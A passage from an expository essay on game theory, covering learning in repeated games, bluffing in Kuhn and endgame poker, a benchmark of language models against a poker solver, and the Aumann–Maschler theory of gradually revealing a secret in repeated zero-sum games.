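Players who meet repeatedly might instead learn each other's strategies from experience. In an infinitely repeated game, each player can start with beliefs about the opponent's strategy, update them after each round and play a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition they call a grain of truth.

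The difficulty is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect for good, which is itself a strategy of the expected kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer belong to the set. Usually a player who learns about a set of strategies has to be more complex than any strategy in it.

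Leike and colleagues' solution is the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one reflective oracle, including everything an ordinary program can do. A player can give positive probability to every strategy in the set and use the oracle to find which action is better given those beliefs. Her own strategy is therefore also in the set, so other players who reason the same way can take it into account. When two actions have equal value, the oracle may randomise. A best response never requires randomising, but even a program with the oracle typically can't compute a deterministic rule for breaking these ties.

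No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one. It writes down provisional answers to more and more questions, checks them for consistency, and goes back to revise them when it finds a conflict. Each answer eventually stops changing, but the program cannot detect when this has happened.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the 2016 paper's proof that its set meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and extends the construction to games with more than two actions. It also corrects the claim that every player has to know that the others are learning in the same way. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues also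 use the oracle to construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

All this assumes that the players know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show how learning can fail if they don't. In their example, Row repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and Column always shows heads. Row wins two-thirds of the time and Column one-third. Each could win every round by changing strategy. But although their beliefs contain a grain of truth, each is almost certain that any change would lead to zero reward for ever, so neither tries one and discovers the mistake.

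Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how much she believes it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This leads her to try enough different actions to learn. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1.

### When learning to predict is impossible

Other results suggest that mutual prediction is very hard. In 1997, Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. As Wyeth and colleagues restate them, the first is that players who use strategies from the set must learn to predict each other. Second, the set must always contain a nearly best response. Third, it must allow simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails. Fourth, for any strategy that randomises, the set must contain a deterministic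 one that only takes actions the randomising strategy was reasonably likely to take.

The conflict resembles Scriven's argument. Suppose Row has a nearly best response in the set. If it randomises, we can replace it with the corresponding deterministic strategy. Column can then beat Row in every round by using the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If Row learns to predict Column, she should match him, but her strategy never matches his choice.

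The oracle-based set avoids this result because it fails the last condition. All programs that can consult the oracle can be put in a numbered list. In round 1, one strategy in the set uses the oracle to predict what program 1 would do, and does the opposite. It does the same with program 2 in round 2, and so on. Every deterministic program is on the list, so in at least one round it takes an action that this strategy would never take.

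*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose Row has a fixed private taste for heads that adds 0.05 to her payoff, and she cares only about the current round. She is indifferent only if she thinks Column will show heads with probability exactly 0.475. At any other forecast, she shows one side for certain. Her forecasts after every possible history of play form a list. If her taste came from a continuous range and didn't influence those forecasts, almost never would any forecast on the list make her indifferent. So she doesn't randomise, and neither does Column. Either they fail to predict each other, or at least one of them is passing up a certain win.

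The failure comes from feedback. Row acts on her forecast of Column, and Column sees what she did, which may change what he does next and make her forecast wrong. Foster and Young show that for some fraction of the time, the probability a player predicts differs substantially from the true one. They also conclude that no learning rule can prevent this in such games if the players are perfectly rational.

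Harsanyi also gave players small private tastes, which in his account produced the equilibrium odds, but he was explaining a single game. In repeated play, if Row's taste changed at random before every round, Column could learn only how often she shows heads. If her taste stays the same, he can learn to predict her next choice from her past ones, and his response then gives her a reason to choose differently.

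Wyeth and colleagues' players escape because their payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers and because the oracle can adjust their beliefs until two actions are exactly equal in value. These are strong assumptions. People rarely know each other's payoffs precisely, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest this may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to start with equilibrium play. If her opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock, she might naturally choose paper, as Kadane and Larkey would advise.

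### An adversary who can model you better

*Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an adversary who can easily predict everything a person will do, including how the person will react to being predicted. The adversary can then treat the person like any other part of the environment and search for the action that produces the most useful reaction. The essay calls this "diagonalizing" against someone, after Cantor's proof that any list of real numbers leaves some out. Similarly, the stronger side can work out which moves the weaker side has prepared for and choose a different one.

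According to habryka, prediction of this kind can only go one way, because mutual prediction would cause an infinite regress. This is right for Gibbard's robots if they can't randomise, but not in general. Two players who both want to meet at the same place can predict each other easily, and players who share a reflective oracle can know the probabilities of each other's moves even in matching pennies.

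In habryka's view, a person facing a perfect predictor can do little more than assume that the adversary will respond optimally, and pick the action with the best worst case. How much this achieves depends on whether the adversary can predict the outcome of the person's randomisation or only the probabilities.

Real adversaries are more limited. They have to gather information about a person, use it to predict what the person will do, and find a way to cause the behaviour they want. For each task, habryka suggests a defence. Removing adversaries from one's surroundings makes it harder for them to gather information, acting erratically makes prediction take more effort, and ignoring sources of information they can control makes one harder to manipulate. He admits the model is crude. It leaves out third parties, such as independent auditors, and doesn't explain how to do well once the adversary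 is gone.

A reader objected in the comments that the list mixes different things. The reader distinguished between hiding information from an adversary and refusing information that comes from one, and added retaliation and keeping the adversary away from anything one cares about. The reader also distinguished randomising with a hidden source, which protects a player's worst case, from merely being erratic, which may be exactly what an adversary who can fully predict you wants. The reader recommended doing nothing where possible and otherwise sticking to a fixed procedure, since hackers and con artists often succeed by getting a system or a person to do something unusual.

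Scriven gave nearly the opposite advice, to increase the number of options. In his Cold War example, the United States can defend only one city well, with a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the Soviet Union may attack either of two cities, a guess about where to put the defences has a 37.5% chance of stopping the attack. With five possible targets, the chance falls to 15%. But Scriven's defender has to guess, and extra options don't help against an adversary who can predict the choice however many there are. They also give that adversary more actions to try to provoke.

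## Poker: hiding a card while the strategy is public

Being predictable is less dangerous for a player who has private information. An opponent may know exactly how often a poker player bluffs (bets on a weak hand) and still not know whether he is bluffing now. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand.

The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts one chip into the pot and draws a card, and nobody sees the third. The first player either passes or bets one more chip. If he bets, the second player can call by matching his chip, or fold and lose the chip she has already put in. If he passes, she can pass too or bet, and if she bets, he must call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins the pot.

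### Solving the three-card game

Some choices are obvious. A player facing a bet should never call with a 1, which can't win, or fold a 3, which can't lose. If the first player passes, the second player should bet with a 3. Kuhn also shows that neither player gains by betting with a 2, because the opponent will fold a 1 and call with a 3.

The other choices must leave the opponent indifferent, as in matching pennies. Suppose the first player bets a 1 with probability x and a 3 with probability z, and the second player holds a 2. If he bets, she can fold and lose 1, or call and either win 2 against a 1 or lose 2 against a 3. Calling and folding are equally good if 2x − 2z = −(x + z), which gives z = 3x, so he must bet a 3 three times as often as a 1.

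Suppose he holds a 1. If he passes, he loses 1. If he bets, he loses 2 to a 3, but against a 2 he wins 1 if she folds and loses 2 if she calls. If she calls with probability c, betting is worth (−2 + 1 − 3c)/2 on average, which equals −1, the same as passing, when c is 1/3. Similar calculations give the other two probabilities.

| | Holding a 1 | Holding a 2 | Holding a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens | bets with probability x | passes | bets with probability 3x |
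| First player has passed and faces a bet | folds | calls with probability x + 1/3 | calls |
| Second player after a pass | bets with probability 1/3 | passes | bets |
| Second player faces a bet | folds | calls with probability 1/3 | calls |

The first player can choose any x from 0 to 1/3, but the second player has only one equilibrium strategy. Whatever x the first player chooses, he loses an average of 1 chip when he holds the 1, loses 1/3 of a chip with the 2 and wins 7/6 chips with the 3. Across the three cards, he loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributes this loss to having to act first.

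### What it costs never to bluff

If the second player never bets a 1, her bets always mean she has a 3. Once the first player realises this, he folds every 2 when she bets, and he bets all his own 3s. Even if she adjusts the rest of her strategy as well as she can, she loses 1/18 per hand instead of winning 1/18.

The first player can stop bluffing without increasing his average loss if he also passes every 3, which is the equilibrium with x = 0. Because he then passes with strong cards too, the second player can't safely bluff whenever he passes. Kuhn calls passing with a 3 "underbidding". But if the first player bets every 3 and never bluffs, the second player folds her 2s to his bets, and he loses at least 1/9 per hand on average, twice the equilibrium loss.

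These costs arise only if the opponent adapts. Against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium strategy, betting with a 1 earns the same as passing.

Kuhn also found that bluffing depends on the size of the bet. If the bet is smaller than the initial stake, the first player always bets with a 3 and sometimes bluffs. If it is between one and two times the stake, the first player passes with every card, and only the second player bluffs. Once the bet reaches twice the stake, neither player bluffs and the game is even, because a bluff loses too much when the opponent holds a 3.

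### Bluffs and calls for a bet of any size

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a last round of betting in which the bettor has a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose. He knows which, but his opponent knows only the probability of each. Let P be the money in the pot and B the size of the bet.

If she calls, she risks B to win P + B. If a fraction f of his bets are bluffs, calling is worth f(P + B) − (1 − f)B to her, compared with 0 for folding. These are equal when f = B/(P + 2B).

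When he bluffs, he risks B to win P. If she calls with probability c, the bluff is worth (1 − c)P − cB, compared with 0 for giving up. These are equal when c = P/(P + B). For a pot of $100, the formulas give:

| Bet | Bluffs as a share of his bets | How often she calls |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 17% | 80% |
| $50 | 25% | 67% |
| $100 | 33% | 50% |
| $200 | 40% | 33% |

Kuhn's game follows the same rule. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs. The first player achieves this by betting with a 3 three times as often as with a 1. When he bluffs, the second player is equally likely to hold a 3, with which she always calls, or a 2, with which she calls one time in three. She therefore calls two-thirds of bluffs, as the formula requires.

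How often the bettor should bluff with a losing hand depends on how often he has a winning one. In an example from *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, he has a winner a quarter of the time and bets the size of the pot, so he should bluff with one losing hand in six. In 24 hands, he bets all 6 winners and bluffs with 3 of the 18 losers, so 3 of his 9 bets are bluffs. With the same bet size, if he has a winner at least two-thirds of the time, he should bet every hand and his opponent should always fold.

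If he never bluffed, she would fold to every bet, and he would win the $100 pot a quarter of the time, for an average of $25. With the right number of bluffs he averages $37.50. The bluffs break even, so the whole increase comes from his winning hands. She now calls half of those bets and pays him another $100 each time.

*The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern on two motives for bluffing. A player may want to seem strong when he is weak, or weak when he is strong. Seeming strong gains him nothing on average against an opponent who calls at the equilibrium rate. He benefits from bluffing because she can't rule out a weak hand when he bets a strong one. *Bayesian Poker* (2013) likewise distinguishes the immediate aim of making stronger hands fold from the strategic aim of keeping the opponent uncertain, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also described.

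If more betting rounds follow, the bettor can bluff much more often. Ferguson and Ferguson work out a version with two rounds and bets the size of the pot. If he has a winner a quarter of the time, he should bet 5/12 of his losing hands in the first round, and bet again with 2/5 of those if she calls. More than half of his first bets are therefore bluffs. She still calls only half the time, because calling doesn't end the hand and she may face a larger bet in the second round.

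### Printing the strategy

The second player in Kuhn's game could show the first player her strategy before every deal. He would learn that she bets with a third of her 1s after he passes and calls with a third of her 2s. He would still lose at least 1/18 per hand on average, whatever strategy he used. The minimax theorem implies that she needs to hide only her card and the result of any random device she uses.

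The randomising device matters because the opponent may be able to see it. Suppose the bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six, so he rolls a die and bluffs on a 6. If his opponent can see the die but not his cards, she knows he has a winning hand whenever he bets after any other roll, and she folds. He averages $25 on those rolls. On a 6 he bets whatever he holds, so she calls and he loses $25 on average. Overall he makes about $16.70 per hand, less than if he had never bluffed.

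The card can leak as well. Ferguson and Ferguson mention players who unknowingly give away their hands through nervousness or hesitation, and a California casino where someone watched the cards through a hole in the ceiling. A player can also reveal his card by betting more with winners than with bluffs. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result by Cutler that he should always bet the maximum in this endgame.

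A player with enough possible hands may not need to randomise. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) describes a model by von Neumann in which each player receives a number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Each player puts in $1, and only the first player may bet, for $2. He should always bet if his number is below 1/9 or above 7/9, and otherwise check, which means declining to bet. The second player should call if her number is above 5/9. A third of his bets are bluffs, as the formula requires for a bet the size of the pot, but he never randomises. His hidden number makes him unpredictable, much as a private taste does in Harsanyi's purification.

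### Does a bluff deceive someone who knows the odds?

*Learning to Bluff* (2007) describes two schools of thought, one holding that bluffing is purely psychological and the other that it is purely statistical. The calculations above favour the statistical view, since they show that bluffing is profitable against an opponent who never gets nervous and knows exactly how often to expect it. But such an opponent might still be deceived.

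In the example with pot-sized bets, the bettor's opponent starts with a 25% probability that he has a winning hand. When he bets, she correctly raises it to 67%. If he is bluffing, her belief is now less accurate, although she has made no mistake. So an individual bluff is deceptive if deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a less accurate belief.

The strategy as a whole, however, makes her beliefs more accurate on average than they were before he acted. When he checks, she knows he has a loser, and when he bets, he has a winner two times in three. He tells her less than he would if he never bluffed, but he doesn't mislead her about how often he has a winner when he bets. He also doesn't lie, since a bet isn't a statement about his cards.

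*The Moral Poker Face* calls bluffing a type of deception and argues that being acceptable in poker doesn't make it acceptable in everyday life, where people lack the poker player's knowledge that bluffing is part of the game. That knowledge lets an opponent discount each bet correctly but doesn't enable her to recognise a particular bluff.

### Attacking by sea in a storm

The blog post *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014) presents a puzzle with the same structure. A coin toss decides whether the sea will be stormy or calm, and only the attacker learns the result. He then attacks by land or by sea. The defender sees which way he is coming and either runs or fights. The table shows the attacker's points, which the defender wants to minimise.

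| | Defender runs | Defender fights |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, by land | 9 | −11 |
| Storm, by sea | −1 | −31 |
| Calm, by land | 9 | −11 |
| Calm, by sea | 9 | 19 |

In a storm, the attacker does better by land than by sea, whatever the defender does. But if he sails only in calm weather, the defender knows that a fleet means a calm sea, so she runs from it and fights every attack by land. He then averages (9 − 11)/2 = −1. His best strategy is to sail whenever the sea is calm and in a third of storms. The defender then does equally well by running from a fleet or fighting it, and the attacker averages 2/3 of a point.

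The post supposes that the defender always fights, so the men who sail into the storm are doomed. On this reading they aren't bluffing, because she never retreats from them. They die so that she will also fight the fleets that arrive in calm weather, which will defeat her.

Always fighting is one of her best responses to his strategy, but it isn't an equilibrium strategy. If he knew she would always fight, he would stop sailing in storms and average 4. In equilibrium she runs from two-thirds of attacks by sea, so a storm attack works as a bluff two times in three. This makes sailing in a storm worth −11 on average, the same as attacking by land.

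According to the post, the strategy is especially strange if the game happens only once, because an attacker who faces a storm will never benefit from the calm-weather battle he is protecting. The post concludes that he needs to be able to commit in advance. If the defender fights fleets, it is because of what she expects him to do in storms, and he can no longer change that expectation once he sees the clouds.

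### Programs that search during play

A chess program can find a good move by looking ahead from the position on the board. In poker this isn't enough, because how the opponent responds to a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose a program opens in Kuhn's game and considers only the card it holds. Against the equilibrium strategy, betting and passing are equally good with a 3, and also with a 1. The program could therefore bet every 3 and pass every 1, but together these choices lose 1/9 per hand to an opponent who adapts.

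A program that searches during play must therefore choose actions for every hand the opponent can't rule out, including those it knows it doesn't have. It must also track how likely each hand would seem to someone who knew its strategy and had seen its bets so far.

For years, poker programs have been able to play well with a public strategy while keeping their cards hidden. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced Cepheus, which plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect counter-strategy would win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Between 2015 and 2020, other researchers built programs that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets.

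In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against one such program, GTO Wizard AI, which their company sells. It approximates equilibrium play and computes its strategy during the game. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em without tools, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck. The table shows average losses in big blinds per 100 hands.

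| Player | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| A program that folds whenever it can't check | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |

The differences among the first three are within the margin of error. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against their usual opponents. Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, about as much as the best language models did.

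That doesn't make them as hard to exploit. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model that bluffs too rarely loses nothing to it, as long as the model takes only actions that the equilibrium strategy also uses. Provost and colleagues found that the models seem to consider one hand at a time and ignore what their bets reveal. For example, when an opponent opens with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraises only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. GPT-5.3 also misread whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands.

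Provost and colleagues partly blame the models' deterministic choices, and Foster's experiments also showed models settling on a single action. But von Neumann's bettor is deterministic too, and his hand is hard to guess because he bets his worst hands as well as his best. A model that did the same would reveal much less about its hand, even without a source of random numbers.

The models in this test date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. OpenAI's best result improved from a loss of 136.2 to a loss of 16 in less than three years. In May, *PokerSkill* (2026) claimed in its subtitle that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers, the programs that calculate equilibrium strategies. Other work, such as *AlphaExploitem* (2026), aims to go beyond equilibrium and win more from weak opponents. This brings back the risk that a bias the program exploits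 may be bait.

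## A repeated game in which one side holds a secret

Poker players get new cards for every hand, so whatever a bet reveals about a player's cards is useless after the next deal. Many secrets last longer. A government that knows what its weapons can do may negotiate for years with one that doesn't, and each offer it makes is a clue to what it knows. Whether it should hide this knowledge depends partly on how far the two sides' interests conflict.

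### When a secret is worth keeping

Someone who decides alone can't lose by learning more, because she can ignore what she learns. The same holds in a zero-sum game, even if her opponent knows what she has learned, since her old maximin strategy still guarantees what it did before. Her opponent can also ignore anything new he learns, so telling him something never raises the payoff she can guarantee. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends a result by Pęski from finite games to a broad class of games with infinitely many actions. The result is that a change in who knows what is safe for a player in every zero-sum game only if it amounts to her learning more, her opponent learning less, or both.

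In a common-interest game, sharing information never lowers the best outcome available, because players who know more can still carry out any plan they could before. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove more generally that if one outcome under the fuller information is best for every player, then it is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. This guarantee fails when the players' interests conflict even slightly. For any range of payoffs without a single outcome that is best for everyone, there is a game in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

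Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example by Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If not, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player contradicts the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each.

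Now suppose that only the first player has seen the card, and the second player knows this. Copying him gives her $2 for certain, while contradicting him pays only if he has named the wrong colour. He gains nothing by naming the wrong colour, since he would then get $2 if she copied him and nothing if she contradicted him. So in equilibrium she copies him, and each gets $2. Seeing the card has cost him $1. If he had seen it without her knowing, she would have contradicted him as before, and he would have won $6 by naming the true colour.

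He loses because she knows that he is informed. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) therefore objects to the usual comparison between the equilibria of two separate games. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game and shows that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium if his information improves and nobody else's changes. In the card game, this condition would require that the second player be no better informed about whether the first has looked.

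An outsider who knows the card could also exploit the two players. If he announced the colour to both, each would lose $1, so together they would pay him up to $2 to stay silent. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, call such an outsider a maven and measure his power by the set of outcomes he can turn into a game's only equilibrium by passing on information.

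Information about an opponent's action can also harm the player who has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses two firms that make the same product, where one chooses its output first. Suppose production is free and the price in dollars is 12 minus total output. If the second firm can't see the first firm's choice, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If it can, and the first firm knows this, the first firm makes 6 units and the second makes 3. The first then earns $18 and the second only $9.

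In both examples, the change could conceivably come from the players moving to a different kind of equilibrium, but each version of the firms' game has only one reasonable equilibrium. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) finds the same effect in games where one player is better informed about economic conditions than a rival. In the only equilibrium, the better-informed player can earn less. She knows more about the economy but may be less sure what her rival will do.

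### A game that reveals its own secret

From 1965 to 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied lasting secrets under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, the work was meant to address gradual disarmament, in which neither side knew its own payoffs.

In the standard, simpler version of their model, chance picks one of two zero-sum payoff tables, A with probability p and B otherwise. Row learns which table it is, while Column knows only p. They then play that table repeatedly, moving at the same time in each round. After each round they see each other's moves, but Column doesn't see his payoff, because it might reveal the table. Both care about their average payoff over many rounds.

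Row can't act on her knowledge without revealing some of it. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates this problem with three pairs of tables. As before, the numbers are what Column pays Row.

| | A: left | A: right | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row: bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose p is 1/2. In a single round, Row should play top in A and bottom in B, which earns her 1/2 on average. If she does this at the start of a long game, Column knows the table from then on. He then plays right in A or left in B, so she earns nothing after the first round and averages 0.005 per round over 100 rounds.

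She can instead play as if she knew no more than Column does. The players are then in effect repeating the average of the tables, which has p in the top left corner, 1 − p in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If Row plays top with probability 1 − p, she earns an average of p(1 − p) whichever column he chooses. This is the most she can guarantee per round without using her secret, and we call it u(p). At p = 1/2 she averages 1/4 per round, or 25 over 100 rounds. She can safely use the secret in the last round, because Column has no later round in which to exploit what he learns, and this adds 1/4 to her total.

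Reversing the signs gives the opposite advice:

| | A: left | A: right | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row: bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If Row ignores what she knows, she is playing the average table, which has the value −p(1 − p), a loss of 1/4 per round at p = 1/2. But she can avoid any loss by playing top in A and bottom in B from the first round, since those rows never lose. Column works out the table at once from her choice, but he can't gain anything from knowing it.

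### Revealing part of the secret

In Renault's third pair of tables, Column has an extra option.

| | A: left | A: middle | A: right | B: left | B: middle | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Row: bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose p is again 1/2. If Row reveals that the table is A, Column plays middle for ever and she gets nothing. If she reveals that it is B, he plays left for ever and she also gets nothing. If she ignores what she knows, both rows of the average table are 2, 2, 0, so he plays right and she again gets nothing.

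She does better by choosing a row at random, with odds that depend on the secret, and playing that row in every round. In A, she picks top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4. In B, these probabilities are reversed.

Out of 200 such games, about 100 would use table A, and Row would play top in 75 of them. She would also play top in 25 of the 100 games that use table B. So when Column sees top, he should believe that the table is A with probability 75/100, or 3/4. When he sees bottom, the probability is 1/4. After top, his options cost him the following amounts per round:

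- Left: 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1

Row therefore averages at least 1 per round. By symmetry, the same is true after bottom. The lottery gives her 1 more per round than either hiding the secret or revealing it.

The lottery works because of how Column's best reply depends on what he believes. Middle is a good reply only if he is nearly sure that the table is A, left only if he is nearly sure that it is B, and right only if he has no idea which it is. The lottery gives him enough information to make right a bad reply, but not enough to make middle or left a good one.

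### The smallest concave function above u

For this game, u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|. Its graph is shaped like an M, with peaks of 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and zeros at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the M would rise to the first peak, run flat to the second and fall again. It would trace the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, which game theorists write as cav u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph.

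Aumann and Maschler's theorem is that the value of the long game is cav u(p). In symbols,

cav u(p) = the maximum of λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂) + …

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are probabilities that add up to 1, and p₁, p₂ and so on are beliefs with λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … = p. Each belief is one that Row's behaviour might lead Column to hold, and λ is the probability that it does.

In this way, Row can bring about any set of beliefs that averages to p. To produce belief p₁ with probability λ₁, she sends the corresponding signal with probability λ₁p₁/p in A and λ₁(1 − p₁)/(1 − p) in B. For the lottery above, these probabilities are (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 and (1/2 × 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/4. If p were 0.4, she would need belief 3/4 with probability 0.3 and belief 1/4 with probability 0.7, so she would pick top with probability 0.5625 in A and 0.125 in B. She would still average 1 per round, compared with u(0.4) = 0.4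 if she hid her information. If p were 0.2, she should reveal nothing, because the string touches the graph there.

The theorem also gives the right answers for the simpler tables. The function p(1 − p) is already concave, so Row should never use her secret, except near the end of a game of known length. The function −p(1 − p) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between, so the string runs flat along zero and Row does best to reveal her secret fully. In the coin game from *Game Theory, Alive*, knowing how the coin fell was worth 1 in a single round. For that game u peaks at 5 when p = 1/2, so if the players repeated it for long enough with the same coin toss, the knowledge would be worth almost nothing per round.

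### Why Row can't do better

Suppose Column knows Row's strategy and updates his belief after every move. His belief after the next move must, on average, equal his current belief, because otherwise he could predict which way he would change his mind. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. His belief must also stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can move. Renault shows that the expected sum of its squared changes over the whole game is at most p(1 − p), or 1/4 when p is 1/2.

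This limits Row because the more her odds in A differ from her odds in B in any round, the more Column's belief can be expected to change. If she spread her use of the secret evenly over 10,000 rounds, his belief could typically move by only about 0.005 per round. So in nearly every round she plays almost the same way in both tables and can earn little more than u at his current belief. His possible beliefs average to p, so her overall average can't be much more than cav u(p).

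Row's advantage depends on the number of rounds, T, and never grows as the game gets longer. For the first pair of tables with p = 1/2, Renault's bound puts the value between 1/4 and 1/4 + 1/√T. The upper limit is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

If Column doesn't know Row's strategy, he can't calculate these beliefs, but he can still protect himself with a method that David Blackwell published in 1956. In the game with three columns, Column keeps two running scores, which are Row's average payoff so far if the table is A and if it is B. When a score rises above 1, he gives that table a weight equal to the excess. He then plays the best mixture against the weighted average of the tables. Since u is never above 1, Row's expected payoff in this weighted average is at most 1, which brings the scores back down. By Renault's bound, the expected excess is at most 8/√T, or 0.08 after 10,000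 rounds, whatever Row does.

### What happens in the laboratory

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had volunteers play games of this kind. The games had similar structures, but the best way to use the secret differed greatly between them when they were repeated. Knowing the secret never hurt the informed subjects, and their advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, as the theory predicts.

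Subjects responded sensibly to the type and length of game but couldn't completely ignore their information when they should have. The working paper reports that the value of information matched the prediction in most cases. The journal version of *Using or Hiding Private Information?* reports only that the results followed the predicted general pattern, though they didn't always match the predicted numbers.

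### Does the lottery mislead Column?

When the table is B, Row's lottery picks top with probability 1/4. She then plays top for the whole game, though it would be the more natural row in A. Column's probability for the true table falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and Row knew this could happen when she chose the lottery. So this draw deceives him in the same sense as a single bluff in poker, again without a lie.

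As with bluffing, though, the strategy as a whole makes his beliefs more accurate. The probability he gives to the true table averages 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, up from 1/2. He also interprets each row correctly, since three-quarters of the games in which he sees top use table A.

Row also gains no special advantage from the draws that mislead Column. After top, Column can play middle half the time and right half the time. Row then averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1 if the table is A and (4 − 2)/2 = 1 if it is B. Column must keep watching her, however, because if the table were B and she could switch to bottom without his noticing, she would average (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

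Column is better off because he can learn from the rows Row plays. If he couldn't see them, Row could play top whenever the table was A and bottom whenever it was B, and would average 2 per round. Because he can see them, she has to choose her rows by a lottery that only partly reveals the table, and she averages 1. Column would do better still if she revealed everything.

This defence of the lottery assumes that Column knows its odds. Suppose he wrongly thinks that Row plays top only in A. He then plays middle whenever he sees top, and Row can collect 4 per round by playing top in B. His beliefs would now be wrong on average as well as in single cases, and Row would be exploiting a false belief about her strategy. Blackwell's method would protect him from this too, because it doesn't rely on any belief about what her rows mean.

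### Other zero-sum games

The theorem still holds under some changes to the model. If Column sees only an imperfect signal of Row's moves, the value is still cav u, but u must allow Row to use the secret in any way he couldn't detect. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces Column with a series of opponents who each play briefly. The result is the same if they see all the earlier moves perfectly, but if they don't, Row can sometimes earn more than she would against a single long-lived opponent.

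Other changes leave the game without a value. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) consider players who judge an endless game by something other than the long-run average. The most Row can guarantee is still cav u, but Column may be unable to limit her to that amount. The game can also lack a value when each side has a secret. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, the most one player can guarantee is −1/4, while the lowest limit the other can impose on her payoff is 0. The game does have a value for any fixed number of rounds, and these values converge as the number of rounds grows, but no single pair of strategies is good for every long game.

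Researchers now use the idea of gradual revelation to solve much larger games. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes Hexner's homing game, in which an evader tries to finish close to a secret target while a pursuer tries to infer the target and keep the evader away from it. Earlier work on such games found that an informed player with two possible secrets never needs to randomise between more than two actions at a time, and the opponent never needs more than three, which greatly reduces the calculation.

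### When the players' interests only partly conflict

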